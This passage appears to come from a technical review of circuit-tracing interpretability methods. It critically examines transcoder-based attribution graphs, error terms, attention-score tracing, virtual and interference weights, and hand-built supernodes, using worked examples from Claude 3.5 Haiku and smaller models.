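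Mao and colleagues also do not say whether they added the transcoders' errors back before measuring the match. If they did, the match would be exact apart from rounding however accurate the transcoders were, so a nearly perfect score would not be evidence about them. If they left the errors out, the replacement models reproduce this narrow kind of decision very well, but the score still cannot be compared with the 50% for varied text.

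*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reaches a "replacement score" of about 0.8 on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. This score is the share of the influence on the output that an attribution graph traces back to the prompt's tokens, with the rest coming from errors. It does not measure how often outputs match, and it can be computed even where the full replacement model would predict the wrong token. Image generators have no next token to match, so *DifFRACT* (2026), which replaced all 32 MLPs of such a model with transcoders, compares the internal representations of the finished images.

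*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* distinguishes reconstruction (how closely each layer's output matches the original's) from replacement (how closely the whole model's predictions match). Its replacement models built from neurons had larger reconstruction errors than transcoders, but their predictions were closer to the original model's. The match in predictions therefore has to be measured directly, because a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee it.

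### An exact match on one prompt

The graphs come from the local replacement model instead, which Ameisen and colleagues build for each prompt in three steps. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and the numbers its normalisation steps divide each vector by. They then replace the MLPs with the transcoder and fix the attention patterns and divisors at their recorded values. Finally, they add the error, y − ŷ, to each layer's output at each position as a constant. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the result behaves identically to the original only on the given input, because the errors were computed on that input.

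One can prove layer by layer that the local model matches the original. The first MLP receives the same vector in both models, because nothing before it has changed. The features compute ŷ, the constant adds y − ŷ, and the total is y, so the next layer also receives the same vector as in the original. Its attention weights are the recorded ones, so its MLP input is the same too, and this argument applies at every later layer. On "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the local model must therefore assign exactly the same probability to "DAG" as the original does.

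The argument holds for any transcoder, so the match results from how the constants are set and is not evidence of a shared mechanism. Even if no feature ever became active, the constants would supply the entire output of every MLP and the match would still be exact.

The choice of transcoder does affect how much the errors influence the output. On one evaluation prompt, a patent text that continues with "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61 for the largest cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. The local model reproduced the original exactly in both cases, but with the per-layer transcoders, most of the influence on the output came from errors that the graph doesn't explain.

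Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation. For example, the line 6x − 9 equals x² at x = 3 and stays close to it nearby. At x = 3.1 the function is 9.61 and the line is 9.6, but at x = 5 they are 25 and 21. Similarly, the local model can be right on its prompt and wrong after a large intervention.

But the comparison is too favourable, because a Taylor line matches the function's slope as well as its value, whereas adding back the errors guarantees only the value. The line 2x + 3 also gives 9 at x = 3, but at 3.1 it gives 9.2, which is already noticeably off. The local model's response to a change depends on the transcoder's weights, and if those differ from what the MLPs do, even a small perturbation can have the wrong effect.

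### Computing the arrows

With the attention patterns and divisors fixed, every route from one feature to the next is linear. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. The weight of the arrow from a source feature s to a target feature t is

- Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activity of the source on this prompt and wₛₜ is how much one unit of its activity adds to the input of the target. To find wₛₜ, one takes the decoder vectors that s writes at its own layer and at the later layers before t, carries each along every available route to the place where t reads, and takes the dot product with t's encoder vector. The sum of these products is wₛₜ. Some routes stay at one position in the residual stream. Others pass through attention heads, which copy information between positions. A head multiplies the vector by a matrix from the model's weights and by the attention weight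 recorded on this prompt.

The path from "Digital" to "say D…" has to go through attention, because the "Digital" features are active on the word itself and the "say D…" features are active at the end of the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Digital" feature has activity 3 and that one attention head at the final position gives that word a weight of 0.5. Suppose also that one unit of the feature's output, once multiplied by the head's matrix, has a dot product of 0.8 with the encoder vector of a "say D…" feature. Then w is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the arrow has weight 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If all other arrows into the "say D…" feature sum to 0.5, its input is 1.7, and it becomes active if its threshold is below that.

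The arrows into a feature always add up to its input. They come from earlier features, the tokens of the prompt and the errors, which have no incoming arrows themselves. Hanna and Ameisen describe how to find all of these arrows with a single backward pass through the fixed network, starting from the feature's encoder vector. Computing a whole graph for the Qwen-3 models, which have up to 14 billion parameters, takes between a few seconds and two minutes.

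### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the part of the graph that matters most for the output. They first replace the arrow weights with their absolute values and rescale them so that the arrows into each node sum to one. If the output receives arrows of 6 and −2, for example, the two sources get shares of 75% and 25%. If the second source gets 40% of its input from a feature Z, then Z has a 10% influence along this route.

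The total influence over routes of every length is A + A² + A³ + …, where A is the matrix of rescaled arrows and each power covers routes with that number of steps. This sum equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. The researchers then keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and after that the arrows that account for about 98% of what remains. They chose these thresholds by hand. Pruning typically leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 arrows.

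A second acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", shows how pruning leaves more of the computation unexplained. At the default threshold, the graph had 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph explains, counting pruned nodes as unexplained. A 95% threshold gave 236 nodes and a score of 0.87, while a 70% threshold gave 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. The short chain from "Digital" to "say DAG" therefore summarises a graph from which the researchers had already removed most nodes. Ameisen and colleagues say they do not measure how much of the behaviour such hand-picked summaries explain, because they deliberately leave out necessary but dull parts.

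### Suppressing a word in the original model

To test an arrow, the researchers go back to the original model, change the output of a group of features and look at what happens later. A cross-layer feature complicates this because it writes to many layers. Suppose a feature at layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the output of the MLP at layer 3 may be partly a response to the output of the MLP at layer 2. If the researchers subtract the feature's contribution at layer 2 and let the model run on, the output of layer 3 already changes in response. Subtracting the contribution at layer 3 as well would count the same effect twice.

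Their solution, constrained patching, is to compute the altered MLP outputs in advance. They choose a range of layers, take the MLP outputs recorded in the normal run, and add the change in the feature's contribution at each layer in the range. They hold the MLPs in that range at these values, so those MLPs can't react to the intervention, and let the MLPs after the range respond freely. The attention patterns stay fixed throughout. If the range ran to the last layer, no MLP could respond and the experiment would test nothing.

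In the acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues set every feature in a supernode to the negative of its normal activity. Suppressing the supernode for a word weakened the one for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened "say DA…", as expected if that supernode combines the two letters. Reversing "say …A" had only a minor effect on the output until the intervention was made five times as strong. Ameisen and colleagues explain this partly by the supernode's size, since it contains one feature and the supernode for D contains six. They also note that it acts on the output indirectly, through "say DA…".

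Two of their choices make it easier for the graph to pass. For each supernode, they tried different layer ranges and showed the one that reduced the output's score most. They also reversed features instead of setting them to zero, because setting them to zero often changed the predictions too little. They attribute this to the features capturing only part of the mechanism, so that a larger push is needed to make up for the rest. This is plausible, but a larger push also takes the model farther from the states it normally reaches, where the Taylor comparison suggests there will be less agreement.

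Ameisen and colleagues also admit that the direct effects in such experiments are "nearly forced to be confirmed". When they suppress "Digital", the change that reaches a "say D…" feature is the change in the activity of "Digital" multiplied by decoder vectors, fixed attention weights and an encoder vector, and the arrow is the same product. If the layer range ends where the target feature reads, the two must agree whatever the original model's MLPs do. Only the knock-on effects provide a real test, because they depend on how those MLPs respond to the change. Suppressing "Digital" does weaken later groups and lower the probability of "DAG".

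Hanna and Ameisen separate direct from indirect effects more cleanly. They had Qwen-3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because "accountant" follows. Strengthening features for the upcoming noun made the models much more likely to write "an" where it was needed. When they repeated this but held all other features at their normal activity, which blocks indirect effects, the benefit largely disappeared, and the intervention hurt about as often as it helped. The features evidently worked through later features, which a calculation of direct effects could not have shown.

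### Measuring agreement across many features

Suppressing a few supernodes can't establish that the arrows are right in general, so Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader test on 20 prompts. They set each feature in the graphs to zero in turn, over a short range of layers from the one where the feature reads to two layers later. They then measured how much the activity of each later feature changed and compared this with the influence that the graph assigned to the pair. The Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of two sets of numbers, was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which others most.

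The correlation leaves out the direction of the effects. Influence in the graph has no sign, so the researchers compared absolute changes, and a feature that excited another would have counted as agreement even where the graph showed suppression. Some of the pairs are also likely to be close neighbours, for which the direct effect is nearly guaranteed. In a related test on the output, total influence predicted the effect of removing a feature better than the direct arrow to the output did, and much better than the feature's activity alone. This supports the indirect routes in the graph, at least for ranking features by their effect.

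Their most demanding test compares the local replacement model with the original as a whole. They perturbed both models at one token position, subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones, and compared the changes layer by layer. The perturbations were random directions, the encoder directions of features, or changes to an earlier feature. They kept the error constants unchanged and fixed the attention patterns in both models. The two models agree exactly when neither is perturbed, so any difference comes from how they respond to the perturbation.

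This test gave a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4 one layer after the perturbation. The paper's appendix gives cosines of 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the kind of perturbation and the layer. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees between the predicted and actual changes, and 0.6 to about 53 degrees. With a cosine of 0.8, the normalised squared error is at least 0.36 even with the best possible scaling. So an error of 0.4 means that, one layer on, the local model gets the size of the change roughly right and errs mainly in its direction.

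As with the direct effects, some of this agreement probably doesn't depend on the transcoder being accurate, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward in both models whatever the MLPs or the transcoder do with it. A transcoder that responded quite wrongly to the vector could therefore still score well above zero in the first layer or two.

In later layers, the direction of the change gradually becomes less accurate, but its size can become drastically wrong, more so with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation divisors cause the errors in size, because normalisation in the original model would adjust to a growing perturbation and in the local model it can't. Per-layer transcoders did about as well on direction. Their error was smaller after one layer but built up slightly faster over several.

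Larger transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs better and match the original model's predictions more often, but in this test the largest ones showed signs of being slightly less faithful in direction too. A transcoder that imitates the outputs better therefore does not reliably imitate the mechanism better, and a researcher who chose one by how often its predictions match the original's could end up with less trustworthy arrows.

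### The acronym graph as parts, as an abstraction and as a separate model

The full replacement model is a separate model, because it runs on its own activations and prefers a different token from the original model on half of the selected prompts. But the researchers could have drawn the same acronym graph even if the full replacement model had completed the acronym with a different token, because the graph comes from the local model, which uses recorded attention and error constants to match the original model's run.

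The graph is more convincing as a decomposition of the MLPs' outputs than of the mechanism that computes them. On this prompt, the feature outputs and error constants add up to the output of every MLP. But some of the features that contribute to the estimate for layer 12, for example, read the residual stream at layer 3, while the original model's layer 12 MLP computes its output entirely from its own input. Even with no reconstruction error, the terms of the sum would not have to correspond to steps that this MLP performs. The suppression experiments don't settle whether the original model has a component for "Digital", for the reasons that apply to any feature.

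The simplified graph works better as an abstraction, as long as we state how little it covers. Its variables are the groups of features, and the interventions suppress those groups on this one prompt, with attention held fixed and the layers selected for the purpose. Within these limits, it mostly predicts which later groups will weaken, but not by how much, and it doesn't cover "National".

Suppression is also a weak way to test an account of how the model spells, because many accounts predict that damaging the "Digital" features would make "DAG" less likely. Even a model that had merely stored something about groups devoted to digital analytics would be expected to show this effect. A sharper test would be an interchange intervention, like those on the equality network, that replaces the activity of the "Digital" features with that of the "Robotic" features and checks whether the model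 now writes "RAG". The acronym experiments only suppress features, so they do not test this prediction.

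## A repeated name and a disguised request: what one graph leaves out

The word "National" plays almost no role in the acronym graph, probably because it acts through the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. On other prompts, the step left out this way is the one that most needs explaining. Tracing can also stop where the transcoder fails to imitate the MLPs, and each graph covers only one prompt.

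An abstraction may leave out anything that its predictions don't depend on. For example, the logic circuit for the equality task skips a whole layer of the network and is still exact, because its remaining rules account for that layer's effect. A decomposition has less freedom, since its units have to make up the whole.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". In the graph, features for the earlier "Sally" have arrows to features that promote saying "Sally" and to the output. The model evidently copied the name from earlier in the text, but the graph doesn't show why it attended to that word and not to "visiting" or "sad".

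An attention head uses one set of weights to decide where to look and another to decide what to copy. For a position q that is collecting information and a position k that might supply it, the head computes a score:

- score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the vectors at the two positions, called the query side and the key side, and W is a matrix built from the head's weights. The softmax function then turns the scores for all candidate positions into attention weights that add up to one. The attribution graph traces the copying and treats the attention weights as constants.

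Earlier research had already explained the part of the computation that the graph for this prompt leaves out. Small models without MLPs contain induction heads, which look for the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph is a kind of step backward from that work.

The same gap appears in a multiple-choice question, where the mechanism is harder to guess. The researchers asked Haiku what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku chose B, and the graph traces this to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial.

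As an abstraction, the frozen graph can be accurate for interventions that leave attention unchanged, and the researchers' tests do hold attention fixed. But the graph has no variable for which option is correct. If someone moved 1945 to option C, the model would presumably attend to that option instead, and the graph would not show this. As a decomposition, the graph is incomplete because it omits the weights that compute the attention scores, which are as much parts of the original model as the weights that copy.

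### What the heads match

To recover the missing half, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write both x_q and x_k as sums of features, plus a constant bias and an error. Multiplying out the score gives one term for each pair of features:

- contribution of features i and j = aᵢ × bⱼ × (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ)

Feature i on the query side has activity aᵢ and vector dᵢ, and feature j on the key side has activity bⱼ and vector dⱼ. The contributions add up exactly to the score when the bias and error terms are included. The researchers also compute how much of each arrow comes from each head, so that they know which heads to examine.

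Kamath and colleagues had to change the graph for this second calculation, because the number of chains of heads that could link two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each arrow spans only one layer. They had also tried adding attention features to the transcoder graphs, but errors built up until they dominated the result. With the autoencoders, influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, so an arrow may hold only very close to the given prompt. On the other hand, they use an autoencoder's encoder only to measure which features are present, whereas a transcoder's encoder is part of a replacement for the MLP.

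In the "Aunt Sally" case, the heads that copy the name appear to combine two searches, one for any name and one for names of aunts or uncles. Earlier heads, which connect first names with a preceding title such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", had given the "Sally" token its "name of an aunt or uncle" features. When the researchers suppressed these features in the attention scores of selected heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names. They had to change 3–10% of all heads, and they suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

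For the question about the war, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads generally tend to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. They could change the model's answer by suppressing these features on option B and injecting them on A or C. This supports the mechanism they had guessed, but it does not fully explain how the "correct answer" features become active. These features seem to draw on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, and the researchers could not trace how those combine, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

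Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" if the question mentions red. The difference lies in which attention heads carry information from the word "banana", because the features on that word that feed the next step are rather generic in both cases. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits and activate features for plausible properties, while others attend when it doesn't fit and activate features for discordant statements. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question, as they had expected. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the scores of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". An experiment that held attention fixed would not reveal this route.

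Explaining a head's attention scores doesn't fully explain its attention pattern, because positions compete for attention. Suppose a head gives "Sally" a score of 3 and one other word a score of 1. After softmax, "Sally" gets about 88% of the attention. If the other word's score rises to 3, "Sally" drops to 50%, although its own score and every contribution to that score are unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can compute the contributions at all positions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered by keeping attention away from a word.

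The number of pairs is also a practical problem. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses autoencoders with 24,576 features on the small model GPT-2, which allows about 604 million pairs of query and key features. The method narrows these to 10,000 candidates for each output feature before looking for the important ones. *Decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* trains one transcoder for queries and one for keys to reproduce only what most affects the attention pattern, because most of the variation in scores concerns positions that softmax reduces to nearly zero.

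Other researchers replace the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sparse stand-in called Lorsa, which separates behaviours that the original heads mix together. The OpenMOSS group combines Lorsa with transcoders in models it calls complete replacement models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool that draws such graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B and lists the feature pairs behind each attention unit. These attention replacements are also trained imitations, so it is again an open question whether they use the original's mechanism. The method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) needs no stand-in, and extracts the signals behind each attention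 decision from a single run of the original.

### Errors on a disguised request

The errors that obscured the World War II case can hide almost the whole computation. Ameisen and colleagues describe a harmful request in disguised wording, which the model refused. Features related to refusal are active where the model's reply begins, so the graph shows the last step. But nearly all the nodes on the disguised tokens are error nodes, which have no incoming arrows, so the trace stops there. The researchers found this unsurprising because the text is unlike the transcoder's training data. The graph doesn't show whether the model worked out what the request meant or refused because garbled text looked suspicious.

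The graph is arithmetically complete because the error nodes supply whatever the features don't. But it doesn't fully explain how the model works, just as a parts list that reads "hour hand, minute hand, everything else" covers the whole of the old clock without explaining how it works.

The errors also matter if we treat the local model as an abstraction, because they change with the input. Write T(x) for the transcoder's output on an input x, and e for its error there. If an intervention changes the input to x′, the original MLP outputs T(x′) + e′, where e′ is the error on the new input. The local model keeps the old error and outputs T(x′) + e, so it is wrong by e′ − e. This may matter little where the errors are small, but if the error makes up most of a layer's output, the graph is a poor guide to how that layer will respond to a change.

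Dropping the errors works no better. Shi and colleagues discuss circuits that Marks and colleagues built from autoencoder features. The circuits small enough to interpret had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 means recovering the full model's performance. Removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable part of the explanation depended on errors that nobody had explained.

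A replacement model that matches the original's predictions better doesn't necessarily leave less unexplained, either. Lindsey and colleagues trained the GPT-2 transcoders further to improve the complete replacement model's match. The KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the share of influence that the graphs traced back to the prompt also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A graph built from all of a model's neurons needs no error nodes, because it uses the original MLPs rather than an imitation of them. But it is also much larger, because it leaves nothing out.

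### Features that are switched off

Attribution graphs show only active features, but a feature can matter because something has kept it inactive. In their companion study of Haiku, the Anthropic researchers found features that lead the model to say it can't answer. When a question is about someone the model knows, such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress these "can't answer" features. When the question is about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", this suppression doesn't happen.

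Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature normally receives an input of 4, that the "known entity" features contribute −6, and that the feature becomes active above a threshold of 1. Its input is −2, so it stays off. An inactive feature has no outgoing arrows, and the graph omits both the feature and its incoming arrows. The −6 therefore doesn't appear in the graph, even though the model might have declined to answer without it.

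The local replacement model contains this feature and its threshold, but the researchers leave the feature out when they draw the graph. Frozen attention and constant errors, by contrast, are built into the local model. Someone who used only the graph as an abstraction could predict that suppressing the "known entity" features would weaken the answer "basketball", but not that it might lead to a refusal.

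Researchers can add an inactive feature by hand, but they first have to suspect that it matters, and there are tens of millions to choose from. Comparing two prompts helps, because a feature that is active for Batkin and inactive for Jordan is an obvious candidate. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest removing active features to see which inactive ones then switch on. Lindsey and colleagues still list how to find the important suppressive links as an open question.

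### Connections that hold on every prompt

One way to look beyond a single prompt is to examine the transcoder's weights directly. The virtual weight between two features is the part of their link that stays the same across prompts. It is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. If the earlier feature is cross-layer, one first adds up the decoder vectors it writes to the layers before the later feature reads. The virtual weight leaves out any part of an arrow that passes through attention. In Haiku's transcoder, virtual weights link "harmful requests" features to features for many specific kinds of harm, and no single graph could show all of these links.

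But many virtual weights have no such meaning. Superposition makes the vectors of unrelated features overlap. For example, the three features at 120 degrees in a plane have pairwise dot products of −0.5 if their vectors have length 1. Researchers call the resulting spurious links interference weights. In the 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game connected it to features with no clear relation to games. A large weight between two features that are never active together has no effect on the model's behaviour.

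To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues bring in data on which features are active together. Expected residual attribution, which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, multiplies the virtual weight by the source feature's average activity over all tokens, counting it as zero wherever the target is inactive. A variant gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

- reweighted link = V × E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]

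V is the virtual weight, aₛ and aₜ are the activities of the source and target, and E is the average over tokens. Suppose the target has activity 4 on one token and 1 on another, and the source has activity 3 on the first and 0 on the second. The average of the source's activity, weighted by the target's, is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 2.4. With a virtual weight of 0.5, the reweighted link is 1.2. A source feature that is never active on the same token as the target gets a link of zero, however large its virtual weight is.

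For the game feature, this removed many unrelated links and kept sensible ones, such as the link with a feature for ultimate frisbee. But it also gave high scores to some extremely small virtual weights, so the ranking depends heavily on which features occur together and less on how the transcoder connects them. It also misses inhibition, for the same reason the graph does. If "known entity" features always switch off "can't answer" features, the two are never active together, so the filter treats a crucial connection as interference.

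### Interference in a one-layer model

Measuring interference properly is feasible only in a very small model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters and fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP. They then wrote out all of the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, including those that determine attention. There are about 331 million, roughly a hundred times the number of parameters in the model. Together with an error term for the transcoder, these weights reproduce the model's computation on any prompt without freezing attention.

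The researchers score each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is the size of its effect on the output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much the model's loss (its prediction error) rises when they remove it. A harmful weight is one whose removal lowers the loss. For a weight w from a source with activity s to an output token with probability p, the formula for effectiveness is

- effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

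A weight of 3 from a source with activity 1 scores 1.125 if the token's probability is 0.5, but only about 0.00045 if the probability is one in ten thousand. A strong push towards a token therefore scores very low if the rest of the model makes that token very unlikely.

One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes by writing "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the token's most effective weights, and its small effect makes the predictions worse. Ranking by effectiveness instead puts "E" second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The "utions" weight comes directly from the original model's input and output matrices, so the transcoder can't have caused the interference.

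Some large virtual weights are meaningful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones connect it to Chinese punctuation and characters. Effectiveness is also an imperfect filter for finding helpful weights. Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 1,111 sampled weights on a billion tokens and found that the most effective were all helpful, while moderately effective ones included both helpful and harmful weights.

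Their calculation also captures some of the inhibition that the other methods miss. For each weight into a feature, it computes how active the feature would have been without that weight, including whether it would have crossed its threshold. One feature is active almost only on line breaks in computer code, although the direct weight from the line-break token is small. Its strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. Attention signals that the text is code, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding to those other tokens.

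Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss), compared with a total of about 3.4 per token. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Keeping only 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, reduced performance considerably. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights, or about eight million. This estimate doesn't account for how the effects of removing many weights might combine.

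The full set of virtual weights is closer to a decomposition than an attribution graph is, because it covers all prompts and includes the computation of attention. But the virtual weights are not separable parts of the original model. Each is a product of the model's own matrices and, in some cases, the transcoder's, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that removing one does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters. The pruned version is a candidate abstraction, but a small rise in loss shows only that its outputs remain good on average, not that the remaining weights would predict the effects of interventions in the original.

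Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of scoring weights would make this description much sparser. They suspect that the units are wrong, and that the model might look far simpler if the description grouped tokens by language or part of speech.

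## Adding 36 and 59: grouping features into supernodes

Turner and colleagues suspect that a network would look simpler if described in coarser units. Ameisen and colleagues already use such units in their diagrams, where most boxes are supernodes, or sets of features that a researcher has grouped by hand. Addition is a good place to examine these groups because a researcher can check what each feature does on every problem.

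### Two routes to 95

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and the model answered 95. Only 10,000 such problems have both numbers below 100. For features active at the equals sign, the researchers plotted the activity on all of these problems in a grid, with one number on each axis. A diagonal line in the grid means that the feature responds to a particular sum, and a regular pattern of dots means that it responds to particular last digits. The grid fully describes when a feature is active on these problems.

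The graph for 36+59 shows several parallel paths. In one, features for a number ending in 6 and for a number ending in 9 activate a group that the researchers label "_6 + _9", which in turn activates features for a sum ending in 5. Other paths represent size at different levels of precision. For example, features for "about 30" and "about 59" contribute to features for a sum of about 92. The paths combine in features for a sum ending in 95 and at the output. If "about 92" means within five or so, 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5, so neither kind of path has to compute the whole answer.

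Features such as "_6 + _9" are called lookup-table features, because each holds something like one entry of an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs them. A feature's input is the sum of one term that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. Suppose a feature were active on exactly the pairs of digits that add up to 5, such as 1+4 and 2+3. Its inputs on 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as its inputs on 1+3 and 2+4, because both totals contain the same four terms. If the inputs on 1+4 and 2+3 both exceed the threshold, the input on 1+3 or 2+4 must exceed it too, so the feature would also be active on a sum that isn't 5. The network therefore needs at least one intermediate step to get from the digits to a feature for their sum.

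The argument also holds for any neuron that applies a threshold to a sum of its inputs, provided that attention is the same on all four problems. So we have reason to expect intermediate steps in the original model regardless of how well the transcoder imitates it. But the argument doesn't show that these steps are the ones the transcoder found.

The lookup step also appears in the virtual weights between features, so it isn't specific to this prompt. To limit interference, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least ten of the 10,000 problems, and most of the links between those features made sense. For example, features for saying a number that ends in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features.

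### Suppressing a digit

To test the diagram, the researchers reversed the features in each supernode, as in the acronym experiments. Suppressing the "_6" group weakened the whole last-digit path, including the "_6 + _9" group and the features for sums ending in 5 and 95, but left the features for a sum of about 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the rough path and left the last-digit path alone. The links closest to a suppressed group are nearly guaranteed to match the graph, but the pattern extends several steps further, which is good evidence that Haiku handles last digits and size separately.

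The model's answers are harder to interpret. With the "_6" group suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98. The last digit of 9+9 is 8, as if the model had added the 9 to itself. But with the "_9" group suppressed, Haiku answered 91, whereas adding the 6 to itself would have given a last digit of 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. In both cases the answer stayed in the nineties and its last digit was wrong. The diagram predicts no more than that, because it doesn't specify what the model writes when the last-digit path fails.

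Other results are also consistent with a rough path and a precise one. Reversing the "_6 + _9" features spread the model's answer over about five numbers, roughly what one would expect if only the estimate of size were left. Reversing the features for a sum ending in 95 spread the answer more widely.

As with the acronym, an interchange intervention would be a stricter test. It would replace the features for 36 with those for 37 and check whether the answer becomes 96. This treats the last digit as a variable with ten possible values.

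### How to make a supernode

Ameisen and colleagues group features into supernodes by whichever shared property matters for the claim they want to make, such as being active in similar contexts, promoting similar outputs, or having similar arrows in the graph. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering features by their decoder vectors or their arrows, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

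The property that matters on one prompt may not be a feature's main property. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode groups features that help to identify Jordan. Some respond to the name "Michael" or to other celebrities, and one responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. The researchers kept the "synergy" feature because it contributes to recognising Jordan on this prompt. On another prompt, it could belong to a different group or to none.

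After grouping the features, the researchers compute an arrow between each pair of supernodes. The weight of the arrow from a source supernode S to a target supernode T is

- weight(S → T) = Σᵢ fᵢ (Σⱼ A′ᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ fᵢ

Here i runs over the features in T, and j over the features in S. A′ᵢⱼ is the share of feature i's input that comes from feature j, taken from the same rescaled arrows that the researchers use for pruning. The factor fᵢ is the share of feature i's input that comes from outside T. The formula therefore averages the share of input that T's features get from S, giving more weight to features that get less of their input from other features in T.

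Suppose T has two features. The first gets 60% of its input from S and 40% from elsewhere, so f₁ is 1. The second mostly amplifies the first, getting 80% of its input from that feature, 10% from S and 10% from elsewhere, so f₂ is 0.2. The weight is (1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (1 + 0.2), or about 0.52. A plain average, 0.35, would make S look less important merely because the transcoder has a second feature that repeats the first.

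The result is a share of input on one prompt. It doesn't give how much T would change if someone changed S, which a causal model needs. Ameisen and colleagues also did not try to quantify how coherent their groups are, and left readers to judge this. They did not measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagram explains, either for addition or for the acronym. The addition diagram leaves out features for "this is a math problem", for example.

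### No single feature for "during"

Supernodes would be unnecessary if each feature represented what a researcher cares about. To check whether features do this, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say during" feature would be. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and the features were more specific in larger transcoders.

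This is feature splitting, in which a larger set of features replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. In feature absorption, a related problem, a narrow feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, and the general feature no longer activates on them. A feature for US cities might then exclude New York and Los Angeles. A smaller transcoder's features would be more general, but it would capture less of the original model's computation.

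Feature splitting also makes it doubtful that the features of any one transcoder are the parts of the original model. If a transcoder with 3 million features has one feature where a transcoder with 30 million has five, at most one of these counts can be the number of parts in the original. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that a single feature often performs only part of one component's function, and that a supernode captures more of that component. On this view, a supernode is a better candidate for a part of the model than any single feature in it.

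### Parts of one thing or cases of one kind

Supernodes group features that are related in different ways, although researchers speak of features "in" a supernode as if they were its parts. The six features in the acronym graph's "say D…" group are active on the same prompt, and their contributions add up. If the original model has a single mechanism for starting a word with D and the transcoder split it into these six features, each feature is part of that mechanism and the group is the whole mechanism.

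The "during" features are related differently. Each is active in its own contexts, so only some are active on any one prompt. A feature for saying "during" before the name of a war, for example, would be a special case of saying "during", as crimson is a special case of red. Grouping such features is abstraction rather than assembly from pieces, because it ignores the differences between their contexts.

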